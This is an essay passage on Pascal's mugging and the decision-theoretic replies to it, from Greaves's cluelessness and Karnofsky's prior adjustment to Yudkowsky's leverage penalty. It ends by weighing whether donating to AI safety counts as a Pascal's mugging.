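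Pascal might say that he can't measure differences this small and should plan not to act on them. Russell (2022) tests a similar idea in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, using another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow in advance for mistakes in his own estimates. In the simplest model, half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so he guesses at random. Each mugger then promises him a 50 percent profit based on his guess.

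Since the guess is worthless, the chance that the mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever Pascal guesses. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are worth about 0.75 days, and Pascal should decline. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to offer the same profit. These are worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should pay. He therefore plans to turn away the muggers who seem relatively honest and give his wallet to the ones who seem most dishonest.

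Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld agrees, but says that a real person can judge trustworthiness to some extent and will still make mistakes about how much to trust his own judgment. Russell's model has no rewards for refusing, so it isn't a direct test of the many-muggers reply. But it suggests that admitting you are bad at estimating tiny probabilities doesn't let you leave them out of the calculation. It changes which offers you should accept, and some will still be large enough to accept.

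### Not knowing which is more likely

Even if Pascal can't show that the probabilities are equal, perhaps he may treat them as equal because he has no reason to think otherwise. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) examines this kind of reasoning in ordinary decisions. Stopping to help an old woman delays you both by a few seconds. You then delay other people, some of whom will conceive a different child as a result, and everything that child does follows partly from your stopping. These effects will almost certainly matter more than the help you gave.

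Greaves argues that the good and bad effects don't balance out over time. They behave more like a random walk, in which a coin toss decides whether each step goes forwards or backwards. After 10,000 steps you will be, on average, about 80 steps from where you started, and the distance tends to grow as you keep going.

The expected values, however, can cancel exactly. Before you act, you have no more reason to think that helping leads to the better child than that walking past does. If you give the two possibilities equal probability, the children contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, however important their lives turn out to be. You can then decide by the visible benefit to the old woman. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

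The philosopher James Lenman objected that this relies on the Principle of Indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probability when you have no more evidence for one than for another. As with the lists of gods, the principle can give different answers depending on how you divide the same possibilities.

But the stories about the old woman avoid this problem. Swapping "help" and "walk past" turns each story into the other, so neither is more finely divided than the other. It would also be strange to be 90 percent confident that helping leads to the better child while admitting you have no reason to think so. So the principle seems safe for mirror-image stories like these.

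Greaves contrasts this with complex cluelessness, where you have reasons on both sides but can't tell how they balance. For example, a charity that saves many children's lives may also affect population size decades from now. There are arguments that this would be good and arguments that it would be bad, and the two sets aren't symmetrical. Greaves says nobody thinks that reasoning from indifference applies in cases like this.

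Before the mugger speaks, Pascal's ignorance looks simple, because nothing connects his wallet with quadrillions of days of bliss. Afterwards it looks complex. The mugger's promise gives Pascal some reason to expect a reward for paying, and the suspicious circumstances give him some reason to doubt it. The bystanders have promised nothing and done nothing suspicious. The stranger says that Pascal has no reason to assign more expected value to one side than to the other. This may be true overall, but it isn't the kind of symmetry that made the old woman's case easy.

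If the remote rewards are exactly equal, Pascal does better to refuse, because he keeps his 10 livres. If he merely can't compare the rewards, the 10 livres won't settle the matter, just as free Sundays couldn't settle it for the skeptic who couldn't rank Duncan's two gods. Pascal may still refuse, since nothing shows that paying is better, but he can't say that paying would be a mistake.

Most people want only permission to refuse from a reply to the mugger, but Hiller and Hasan claim more than that. They say that classical decision theory has no trouble with cases like this. Under that theory, Pascal decides what to do by comparing two expected values. If he can't compare them, the theory doesn't require him to keep the wallet.

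### More than one way to pair

Hiller and Hasan also let Pascal cancel one whole series of possibilities against another, as long as he can match their members one to one. When the series are infinite, the result can depend on how he matches them.

Suppose that paying and refusing each have a one-half chance of bringing 2 days of bliss, a one-quarter chance of 4 days, a one-eighth chance of 8 days and so on. The chance of 2ⁿ days is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possibility is worth one expected day. (To make the example realistic, you could multiply all the probabilities by some tiny number.) If Pascal matches equal rewards, everything cancels. But he could also set aside the first reward for paying, then match the second with the first reward for refusing, the third with the second, and so on, which leaves paying ahead by one expected day.

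| Reward for paying | Equal rewards matched: reward for refusing | Days left over | Pairing shifted by one: reward for refusing | Days left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days, chance 1/2 | 2 days, chance 1/2 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 4 days, chance 1/4 | 4 days, chance 1/4 | 0 | 2 days, chance 1/2 | 0 |
| 8 days, chance 1/8 | 8 days, chance 1/8 | 0 | 4 days, chance 1/4 | 0 |
| and so on | and so on | 0 | and so on | 0 |

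Both ways of pairing the rewards use each one exactly once, but the shifted pairing puts paying ahead by a day, which is the value of the wallet. If Pascal shifted the pairing by 100 places instead, paying would be ahead by 100 days, and if he shifted it the other way, refusing would be ahead. The result depends on the pairing because both expected totals are infinite.

The stranger's original rule excludes the shifted pairing, because it requires both members of each pair to have the same reward and the same probability, and 4 days at one chance in four is not the same as 2 days at one chance in two. This version of the reply is easier to defend because, if paying and refusing give Pascal the same chance of every size of reward, he can call them equally good, apart from the wallet, without summing an infinite series.

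But under this rule, the offers cancel only if their probabilities match at every size of reward. Suppose the mugger's word makes each reward for paying one part in a million more probable than the same reward for refusing. Each pair in the table then leaves a surplus of a millionth of a day, much as each later term did when the Boss brought in her extra muggers. After a million pairs, the total surplus would be worth as much as the wallet, and it would keep growing without limit.

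## What kind of claimant the mugger is

The rewards for refusing cancel the mugger's offer only if his word is almost no evidence that he will follow through. One way to judge the strength of that evidence is to ask what kind of claimant he is and how often such claimants follow through. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2007 post, where the mugger threatens to use powers from outside the Matrix to harm people, readers disagreed about whether he counts as a person.

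One reader asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely. Someone answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The objection was that the mugger claims not to be a person in the ordinary sense. If his claim is true, what we know about people may not apply to him. If it is false, he still isn't a typical person, because he began with an outrageous lie to get money.

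The objection is clever because it works whether or not the mugger is lying. The reply was that any thinking being is a person in a broader sense, so what the mugger says should still be connected, if more weakly, to what he does. But a being who threatens people only to test them might have nothing in common with us.

The mugger fits at least four groups, and they give very different answers.

| Group | What we know about it | What it suggests about the mugger |
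|---|---|---|
| People who make promises | They usually keep ordinary promises | He will probably deliver |
| Strangers who want money and offer something fantastic in return | There is no good evidence that any has delivered | He almost certainly won't deliver |
| Beings with unexplained powers | There are no confirmed examples | Nothing either way |
| People placed to affect vast numbers of others | They must be rare compared with the people they affect | The more people he mentions, the less likely his story is |

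Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics, which here means strangers who want money. Their record makes it unlikely that the mugger will keep his promise, but not unlikely enough to offset a huge payoff. Suppose a million such strangers had made promises and none had kept them. You could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about three in a million keep their promises. At three in a million, a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days would still have an expected value of three trillion days.

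Ordinary threats are easier to assess than the mugger's, because there are no experts in dealing with people from outside the Matrix. One commenter said he would defer to the police if a man had a bomb in a school, since they have experts in dealing with such people.

A record of honesty doesn't help the mugger much either. Another commenter imagined a mugger you already know, who has made small threats before and always told the truth about them. Someone replied that this friend would still be far more likely to have a brain disease that causes compulsive lying than to be able to break the laws of reality and yet spend his time asking for spare change.

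### Why a wizard would want a wallet

The serious argument in the joke about spare change is that if beings with vast powers rarely need money, a request for money is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. Some people call this the James T. Kirk argument, after the *Star Trek* captain who asks a supposed god why a god would need a starship.

Bayes's theorem, the rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that, before anyone asks him for money, Pascal gives any stranger a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of having magical powers. This is the figure he gave Bostrom's mugger. Suppose also that a being with these powers has a one-in-a-million chance of asking for his wallet, and an ordinary stranger in an alley has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Once the stranger has asked, the probability that he has powers is

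(10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶) / (10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶ + (1 − 10⁻¹⁵) × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸.

The request has made it a thousand times less likely that the mugger has powers. Bostrom's Pascal also gave a mugger with powers a one-in-ten chance of using them to keep his promises, so the chance that the mugger delivers is now 10⁻¹⁹. The promise of 10¹⁸ days is therefore worth a tenth of a day in expectation. The wallet is worth a day, so Pascal should refuse.

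But the mugger can promise 10²¹ days, which makes the offer worth 100 days again, as it was before Pascal thought of this argument. Asking for a wallet is equally suspicious however many days the mugger promises, so the request reduces the probability by a fixed factor, and a larger promise can always make up for that.

The size of the reduction is also disputable. These figures cover only the request for money, but the mugger also claims magical powers, which ordinary robbers hardly ever do. If one ordinary stranger in a billion would make the whole speech, and one magical being in a million would, then hearing it makes the powers a thousand times more likely. It is also easy to invent reasons for a powerful being to ask for money. In Yudkowsky's later version of the story, for example, the mugger wants a video to show at a decision theory conference.

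### Larger promises, smaller probabilities

The mugger can win by naming a larger number unless the probability Pascal assigns to the promise being kept falls as the promise grows. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) begins with a contest to name the higher number, which the second player can always win. In the next version, you name *n*, your opponent names *m*, and your opponent wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1, which is still the case whenever *m* is larger than *n*.

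Baumann treats Bostrom's mugging as a version of another game, which he calls Looks Like A Tricky Game. Pascal first names his odds, and the mugger then chooses how many days to promise. According to *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, Baumann answers that the probability that the mugger is honest should depend on how much he promises. The mugger then loses the advantage of going second, because Pascal can name new odds each time the mugger names a number.

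There is a good reason to find larger promises less credible. A liar can promise any amount, while an honest mugger can promise only what he can deliver, so liars probably make up a larger share of the people who make larger promises.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post described how he would react to someone who demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill people. He would be worried by a threat to kill one person, very slightly less worried by a threat to kill ten, and about a tenth as worried by a threat to kill a thousand. He would ignore a threat to kill a million. If his worry tracks the expected number of deaths, he must find the threat to a thousand people about 10,000 times less believable than the threat to one. For him, credibility falls faster than the threat grows, so larger threats don't work.

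Yudkowsky replied with the example of the first nuclear physicists, who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't skip the calculation by assuming that such a terrible result must be improbable. Physical laws don't depend on how many people would die, and small events can have enormous effects, as the first self-replicating molecule did.

I think both are right, because they are talking about different groups. The commenter is judging people who make threats, so his argument doesn't apply to a bomb. The economist Robin Hanson drew roughly this distinction in a comment under the post. He suggested assuming that situations in which many people get hurt have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about, rather than assuming that such situations are improbable. The physicists can then still worry about their bomb, but the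 assumption doesn't settle how quickly Pascal's probability should fall.

### Adjusting the promise towards experience

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a formula for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He starts with how people read reviews. A restaurant that averages 4.75 stars from 200 reviews is probably better than one with 5 stars from three reviews, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate accounts for this by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88.

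Karnofsky applies the same idea to claims about how much good an act will do. You start with a prior, based on what acts of that kind usually achieve, and combine it with the new estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the result is an average of the two in which each is divided by its variance, a measure of how spread out it is:

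adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

For the mugging, he supposes that your acts have had an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that 1 is the size of a typical effect. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The mugger's offer has an estimated value of *X*. This estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so its error has a standard deviation of *X* as well. Then

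adjusted value = (0 / 1 + *X* / *X*²) / (1 / 1 + 1 / *X*²) = *X* / (*X*² + 1).

For large *X* this is just under 1/*X*, so a bigger promise is worth less. Karnofsky contrasts this approach with the apparently cautious method of assuming a 99.99 percent chance that the offer is worthless.

| Estimated value of the offer (*X*) | Value after Karnofsky's adjustment | Value with a 99.99 percent chance that the offer is worthless |
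|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The cautious method starts out far more skeptical, but it discounts every promise equally, so the mugger can overcome it the same way he overcame the argument about the wallet.

Karnofsky's result depends on assuming that the error in the estimate grows as fast as the promise. If you thought the estimate was off by about 10 units however much the mugger promised, the adjusted value would be *X*/101, and the mugger could again win by promising more. The assumption seems fair when no evidence supports the number, but accepting it means accepting most of the conclusion.

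The bell curve is harder to defend. It gives a value ten standard deviations above average a probability of only about 10⁻²³. In a comment under GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought a bell curve was wrong for the mugger's case. He said it doesn't quite fit health programs either, since some save almost as much money as they cost and so do an enormous amount of good per dollar of net cost.

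BeerAdvocate can calculate its prior from all the beers on the site, but it is less clear what to average for the mugger. You could use everything you have ever done, or only the times you gave money to strangers. Karnofsky acknowledges this: "To have a prior, you need a reference class, and reference classes are debatable." He thinks his intuition draws on many classes and is often more accurate than a formula that includes only what he can name and justify. That may be true of an experienced person, but it doesn't help someone whose intuitions about the mugger are in dispute.

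### The leverage penalty

Hanson's suggestion can be developed into an argument that the probability falls in inverse proportion to the number of people at stake. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*. In a world where the fate of *N* people depends on one person's decision, someone who knows only that they live there has about a 1 in *N* chance of being the one who decides. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an event, and for up to ten such events in each person's life. This raises the upper limit on the probability to 100/*N*, which is still inversely proportional to *N*.

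With the simpler limit of 1/*N*, the expected number of people you save by paying the mugger is at most

(1/*N*) × *N* = 1,

whether he promises to save a thousand people or 3^^^^3. He gains nothing by naming a larger number.

The relevant group is the last one in the table, people placed to affect vast numbers of others. We can tell without any records that its members are rare, because a world can't contain *N* people who each decide the fate of all the others. This gives Pascal the reason for his choice of formula that he lacked when Hiller and Hasan's mugger accused him of choosing it to save his wallet. In his first formula, the probability fell as *N* grew at about the rate this rarity implies.

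The penalty doesn't work by itself. Suppose a mugger offers to save *N* people for $5, and you give him a probability of exactly 1/*N*. You expect to save one life, which is a good price. But you could also ask him to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times as likely, so you still expect to save one life, for $4.99 less. He could also have named infinitely many other numbers, and if each adds one expected life, the total is infinite.

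Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity prior. A hypothesis whose shortest program is *K* bits long contributes at most about 2⁻ᴷ × (1/*N*) × *N* = 2⁻ᴷ lives. The sum of these contributions is finite, so the calculation should give an answer. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, the expected number of lives saved is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is too small to justify giving him even a penny.

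### A hole in the sky

Yudkowsky supports the penalty but also gives the best-known objection to it. In his story, a man offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, and you refuse because the chance that you could affect so many people is about one in a googolplex. The man's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them, a hole edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. You tell him that this still isn't enough evidence to overcome such a small probability.

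You are applying the penalty correctly. Each bit of evidence can double the odds of a hypothesis, so a hundred bits are enough to convince you that a coin produced one particular sequence of a hundred heads and tails. You would need more than a googol bits to overcome odds of a googolplex to one, and your brain receives perhaps a million a second. Long before you had enough evidence, it would be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced false evidence. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this Pascal's Muggle, after the *Harry Potter* word for a person without magic.

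A few days later, a colleague at your physics institute shows you simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. You notice that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, whose existence would depend on what we do now. You tell her the equations must be wrong. This case is more troubling than the alley because she has no motive to deceive you, and you reject good science only because of how many people it would let us affect.

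The penalty causes no such trouble at the scale of the universe we can see. *Pascal's Muggle* supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the future of those galaxies depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The leverage penalty gives us a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being in that position. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room provides far more.

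With a googolplex of people, the Muggle's refusal may be more reasonable than it looks. Among so many minds, some will hallucinate a burning hole in the sky purely by chance. If almost everyone who seems able to save a googolplex of people is hallucinating, you probably are too. The relevant group is now everyone with experiences like yours, and the penalty requires you to think those experiences are as rare as the power you seem to have. On this reading, your colleague can still accept her equations, but she has to doubt that she is really living on Earth before all those descendants exist, which I don't find much more comfortable.

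Yudkowsky warns against a looser version of this argument, which puts you in a "reference class of deluded people who think they're important". If you start with a one-in-a-million chance of being important, ordinary evidence should be able to overcome those odds. But if you treat every piece of evidence as a possible delusion, no evidence can take you out of that reference class.

### Paying a man you don't believe

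It is possible to keep the leverage penalty and still react to the hole in the sky. Suppose that what you saw was a billion times more likely if the mugger was telling the truth. The probability that he will save *N* people rises from 1/*N* to 10⁹/*N*, and the expected number of lives saved is

(10⁹/*N*) × *N* = 1 billion.

You therefore hand over the $5, although you are still practically certain that he is lying. If he had named a larger number with the same evidence, the offer would have been worth the same. Your decision depends on how good his evidence is rather than on how much he promises, which is what most people wanted from a reply to the mugger.

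Even so, Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious". He says he would refuse at first, then revise the prior itself when the sky opened. If you gave something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence that favored it by ten billion to one, it would be more sensible to ask whether the evidence was weaker than it seemed, or whether 10⁻¹⁰⁰ had been a mistake, than to update to 10⁻⁹⁰.

The mugger can reasonably reply that if the hole in the sky would convince you, you must already give his story a high enough probability for evidence of that strength to make it believable. Yudkowsky puts an extremely generous limit of 10^(10²⁶) to one on the strength of the evidence a human being could ever receive. A coherent reasoner who could be persuaded must therefore start with a probability of at least roughly one in 10^(10²⁶). Multiplying that probability by 3^^^3 lives still gives an unimaginably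 large expected benefit, so by the mugger's argument you should pay him before he has shown you anything.

Yudkowsky admits that his refusal is incoherent, and defends it by comparing himself to someone who doesn't know everything that follows from a set of mathematical axioms. Such a person might give a theorem a probability of 50 percent, then raise it to 91 percent on seeing a step that makes the proof obvious, even though the theorem followed from the axioms all along. Similarly, seeing the sky open could show you that you had reasoned badly about your prior, while imagining it would not.

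This fairly describes how sensible people change their minds, but it isn't yet a rule, because it doesn't specify how surprising the evidence must be before you abandon your prior, or what you should replace it with. If you do follow a fixed prior and value every life equally, the mugger's argument still holds. Either no evidence could convince you that you can save 3^^^3 people, or you should already be paying strangers who say you can.

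### One victim instead of many

The leverage penalty depends on the number of people affected, so a mugger can try to avoid it by threatening only one. In *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a commenter suggests that he could threaten you alone, with a loss of utility 3^^^3 times as large as the loss of $5. Being in a position to affect one person is not unusual, and the limit of 1/*N* has no effect when *N* is 1, but the stakes are as large as before.

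Bostrom's original mugger already works this way, since he promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. We can extend the argument to him by counting days instead of people. If the mugger is telling the truth, Pascal will live for at least 10¹⁸ days and make this decision on only one of them, so the chance that today is that day is at most 10⁻¹⁸. The offer is then worth at most one day, the same as the wallet.

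Counting days doesn't help if the mugger threatens a single second of pain that is 3^^^3 times as bad as an ordinary one. Yudkowsky mentions a more general version of the penalty, which counts the causal parts of a world instead of its people. This version would apply to the threat if such pain required a mind with vastly more parts than ours, but not if an ordinary brain could suffer that much.

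The person who received this threat in *Alternate approaches* doubted that anyone could experience so much. He thought it might be physically impossible, like climbing higher than Mount Everest. He may well be right, but his reply sets a limit on how bad one person's experience can be. If Pascal refused because of that limit, it would no longer matter what kind of claimant the mugger was.

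## A donation to AI safety: whose probability counts

Some researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone, and people who work on AI safety try to prevent that. Critics sometimes call a donation to this work a Pascal's mugging, because the donor gives up money now for a small chance of an enormous benefit. Supporters often reply that the danger isn't improbable.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this reply. Its writer asked people in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. They gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody gave one in a sextillion (10²¹) and then appealed to the size of the future. The writer's own guess is about 1 percent, roughly the chance that someone has red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

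### The difference one gift makes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply uses the wrong probability. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, and he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50 percent.

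The reply is obviously bad. The 50 percent is the risk if you keep your wallet, but you would be paying for a reduction in that risk:

expected benefit = (risk without the gift − risk with the gift) × what is at stake

The stranger changes the result only if he is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so giving him your wallet reduces the risk by half of one in a bajillion. With 10 bajillion people at stake, you would save five of them on average. Bostrom's mugger made the same kind of offer. The 50 percent only limits how much risk the stranger could remove.

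Thornley nevertheless thinks the critics are wrong about AI safety, because one person's chance of averting a catastrophe isn't that small. The outcome is unsettled, and you are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will affect it most, so you can influence them through other people.

That may well be higher than one in a bajillion, but Thornley doesn't give a figure, and the same acquaintances connect those leaders to many people who want other things from them. If each of four steps had a one-in-100 chance of success, your message would have a one-in-100-million chance of getting through. His argument is also about personal influence, whereas a donor depends on what an organization does with the money.

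A comment under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a rough upper limit on one worker's chance of averting the catastrophe, which is the chance that everyone working on the problem will jointly avert it, divided by the number of people. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, the average is one in a million each. The figure could be much lower for someone an employer could easily replace.

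Thornley's readers pointed out that people who cite the high risk are often discussing what a government should do. Citing the risk is a better reply in that context, because if a catastrophe is likely, a powerful state can probably make it less likely. You can't assume the same about one donor.

### Judging a million gifts together

Another reader of Thornley's post objected to judging each act separately. Suppose a huge number of acts are available instead of one, and that doing them all would make heaven certain and require a comparatively small sacrifice. Someone who rejects each act because its own chance of mattering is tiny will reject them all, and everyone may go to hell.

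Here are some illustrative numbers for AI safety. A million people each consider giving $1,000, and each gift would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Together the gifts would lower it by

1,000,000 × (1 / 100,000,000) = 1 / 100.

A donor who ignores any effect smaller than one in a million will reject every one of these gifts. But if he could fund the whole project for $1 billion, he would count the full percentage point. His answer depends on how he divides up the same spending, much as dividing Christianity into three gods changed the answer to the Wager.

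The philosopher Petra Kosonen uses a similar example in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and we have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. Launching them all would almost certainly save us. According to a summary of the paper, she thinks that, plausibly, we should take other people's decisions into account and ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of success.

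A commenter on the *Summary* asks why a utilitarian should care about the group's chance. A donor can choose only whether she herself gives, not whether others do. Kosonen considers two ways to take other people's gifts into account. The first is rule utilitarianism, on which people should follow the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. The second is evidential decision theory, on which a donor's own choice is evidence about what similar people will choose.

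The objection is fair, but a donor who maximizes expected utility doesn't need either theory. On these figures, her gift lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, whatever the other donors decide. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average. The group's total matters mainly to someone who would otherwise ignore those 80 lives because the chance is so small.

Small chances don't always add up, though. Whether Bostrom's mugger has magical powers is a single fact, and Pascal giving him a hundred wallets wouldn't make the powers a hundred times more likely. AI safety could be similar. Suppose the research can work only if one particular theory is true, and that theory has a one-in-100-million chance of being true. Then a million gifts together still have at most a one-in-100-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Their combined chance can reach one in 100 only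 if each gift contributes to research that has at least that chance of succeeding.

### Risks of one in a million

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposes that worries about Pascal's mugging shouldn't apply to probabilities of one in a million or more, because people routinely prevent or insure against such risks and others think them prudent for doing so.

Its main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would probably come to no harm, but nobody thinks the pilots who train are falling for Pascal's mugging. Astronomers also look for asteroids large enough to kill everyone, although the chance of a collision is between one in a million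 and one in 10 million per century.

Kokotajlo (2018) similarly finds it hard to reject mainstream projects for the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But a person can judge seatbelts by their effect over a lifetime. A commenter puts the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about 1 percent, and seatbelts remove a noticeable part of it. Someone who ignores chances below one in 1,000 over her whole life could therefore wear a seatbelt and still refuse to give to AI safety.

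Voting is harder for her to justify. The essay estimates that one vote in an election with *n* voters has between a 1/*n* and a 10/*n* chance of deciding the result. With 100 million voters, that is one in 10 million at best, and nobody votes often enough to raise their total chance to one in 1,000. If she votes to help the country, she is relying on a very small chance of a large benefit.

The comparison with aviation has a different weakness, which is that airlines have records of millions of flights. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell commented under the essay that a probability is Pascalian less because it is small than because it lacks good evidence. He would accept a well-tested astronomical model's estimate that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, but not a number that somebody had more or less made up.

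Another commenter worried about estimating the effect of a year's work on AI safety by multiplying five uncertain numbers. If each were ten times too high or too low, and all five erred in the same direction, an estimate of one in a million could be one in ten or one in 100 billion. The essayist replied that people should lower an estimate that seems outlandish, by a factor of a thousand if necessary, and then act on the lower number. This resembles Karnofsky's adjustment for the mugger. Lowering the estimate is more consistent than rejecting it outright, but two donors can still disagree about the factor, which may determine whether the gift is worthwhile.

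### From one donation to every errand

If a donor should act on tiny chances of saving humanity, the same reasoning is hard to confine to donations. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) shows this with a descendant of Pascal who is drinking in a pub. A stranger without a wallet asks him for a pint and says that humanity will die if he refuses. The stranger claims that a secret organization is about to release a plague, and that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on.

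Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If that part is true, he gives the rest one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for the whole story. The stranger has brought some academic papers, which suggest that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. The pint therefore saves

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

on average. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 percent likely to die out early anyway. This reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 (the paper prints 200). He buys the pint.

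The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life. Suppose he is choosing between two supermarkets. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, so he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents a risk for the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make a politician who shops there more impulsive. He proposes to treat the two risks as equal and choose whichever shop he likes. The stranger replies that having a story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally plausible, and with ten quadrillion lives at stake, the slightest difference matters more than which shop he prefers. Pascal will have to think about extinction before every errand, and might even have to kill someone if the calculation favoured it.

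Hiller and Hasan's many-muggers reply would help Pascal only with risks that are offset by equal and opposite ones. You could reverse the envoy story by imagining one who is about to start a war, so that a crash would save humanity. But if envoys prevent more wars than they start, the two stories don't cancel exactly.

A gift to AI safety isn't symmetrical in this way, because the people who receive it are trying to lower the risk, though they could also raise it by accident. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* mentions researchers who give decision makers a false sense of safety, and others who draw people into making AI more powerful. It also repeats a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that worries about AI catastrophe helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that build advanced AI.

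Suppose a gift has a three-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-100-million chance of causing it. On net, the gift lowers the risk by one in 100 million, as in the earlier example. If the chances were reversed, a million such gifts would raise the risk by one percentage point. Judging the gifts together makes their total effect easier to notice, but doesn't show whether that effect is good.

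### How much of the future has to count

Balfour's calculation needs ten quadrillion future people. According to a comment under *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, critics have in mind the small probability that so many people will ever exist. They accept that extinction may be likely, but doubt that the future will contain the vast populations that supporters multiply by. A high risk of extinction strengthens this criticism because it makes such a future less likely. Tarsney (2020), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, likewise finds that on some plausible views of the world, the utilitarian case for putting the far future first depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

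The case for a donation may not depend on so large a future. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least one in 100,000. She assumes that AI poses a 0.1 percent risk of extinction over the next century and that the money would remove a hundredth of that risk. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill uses the same figures to explain why critics find such spending fanatical when the money could help many people now with near certainty.

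If you count only the 8 billion people now alive, the $1 billion saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Kosonen compares this with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets and which she assumes saves about 2.5 lives per $10,000, or one per $4,000. Bed nets therefore save about three times as many lives per dollar. By her calculation, AI safety comes out ahead if humanity would otherwise last another 265 years, which is far less than Balfour's billion years. On these figures, the main question for the donor is whether $1 billion really reduces the probability of extinction by one in 100,000.

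### Prophets of doom and dangerous technologies

The essay *Pascal’s Mugging and AI Safety* compares predictions of AI catastrophe with the claims of con artists who pretend to be aliens who need money. If everyone paid such people, the world would spend all its resources on them, so it makes sense to ask for evidence before paying. The reference class is people who make alarming claims, and a critic could add the many prophets who have wrongly announced the end of the world.

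*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* uses a different comparison class, made up of technologies whose own engineers take seriously the question of whether their work might kill everybody. This class includes things like nuclear bombs and bioengineering, which governments ought to regulate carefully. The same question would puzzle people working on electric aircraft or malaria vaccines.

The choice between these classes makes a large difference. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases. Suppose 200 prophets have predicted the end of humanity and all were wrong. The rule gives the next one a 1/202 chance of being right, or about 0.5 percent. If the class is instead two dangerous technologies, neither of which has killed everyone, the rule gives the next one a 1/4 chance of doing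 so. Most of that 25 percent comes from the imaginary cases, because two real examples can tell us very little.

Even judged by the prophets' record, the risk is nowhere near as low as the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. That record is also biased, because nobody would have survived to write down a correct prediction of human extinction. Predictions of smaller disasters, such as wars, epidemics and reactor accidents, are more informative because we can check how often they were right.

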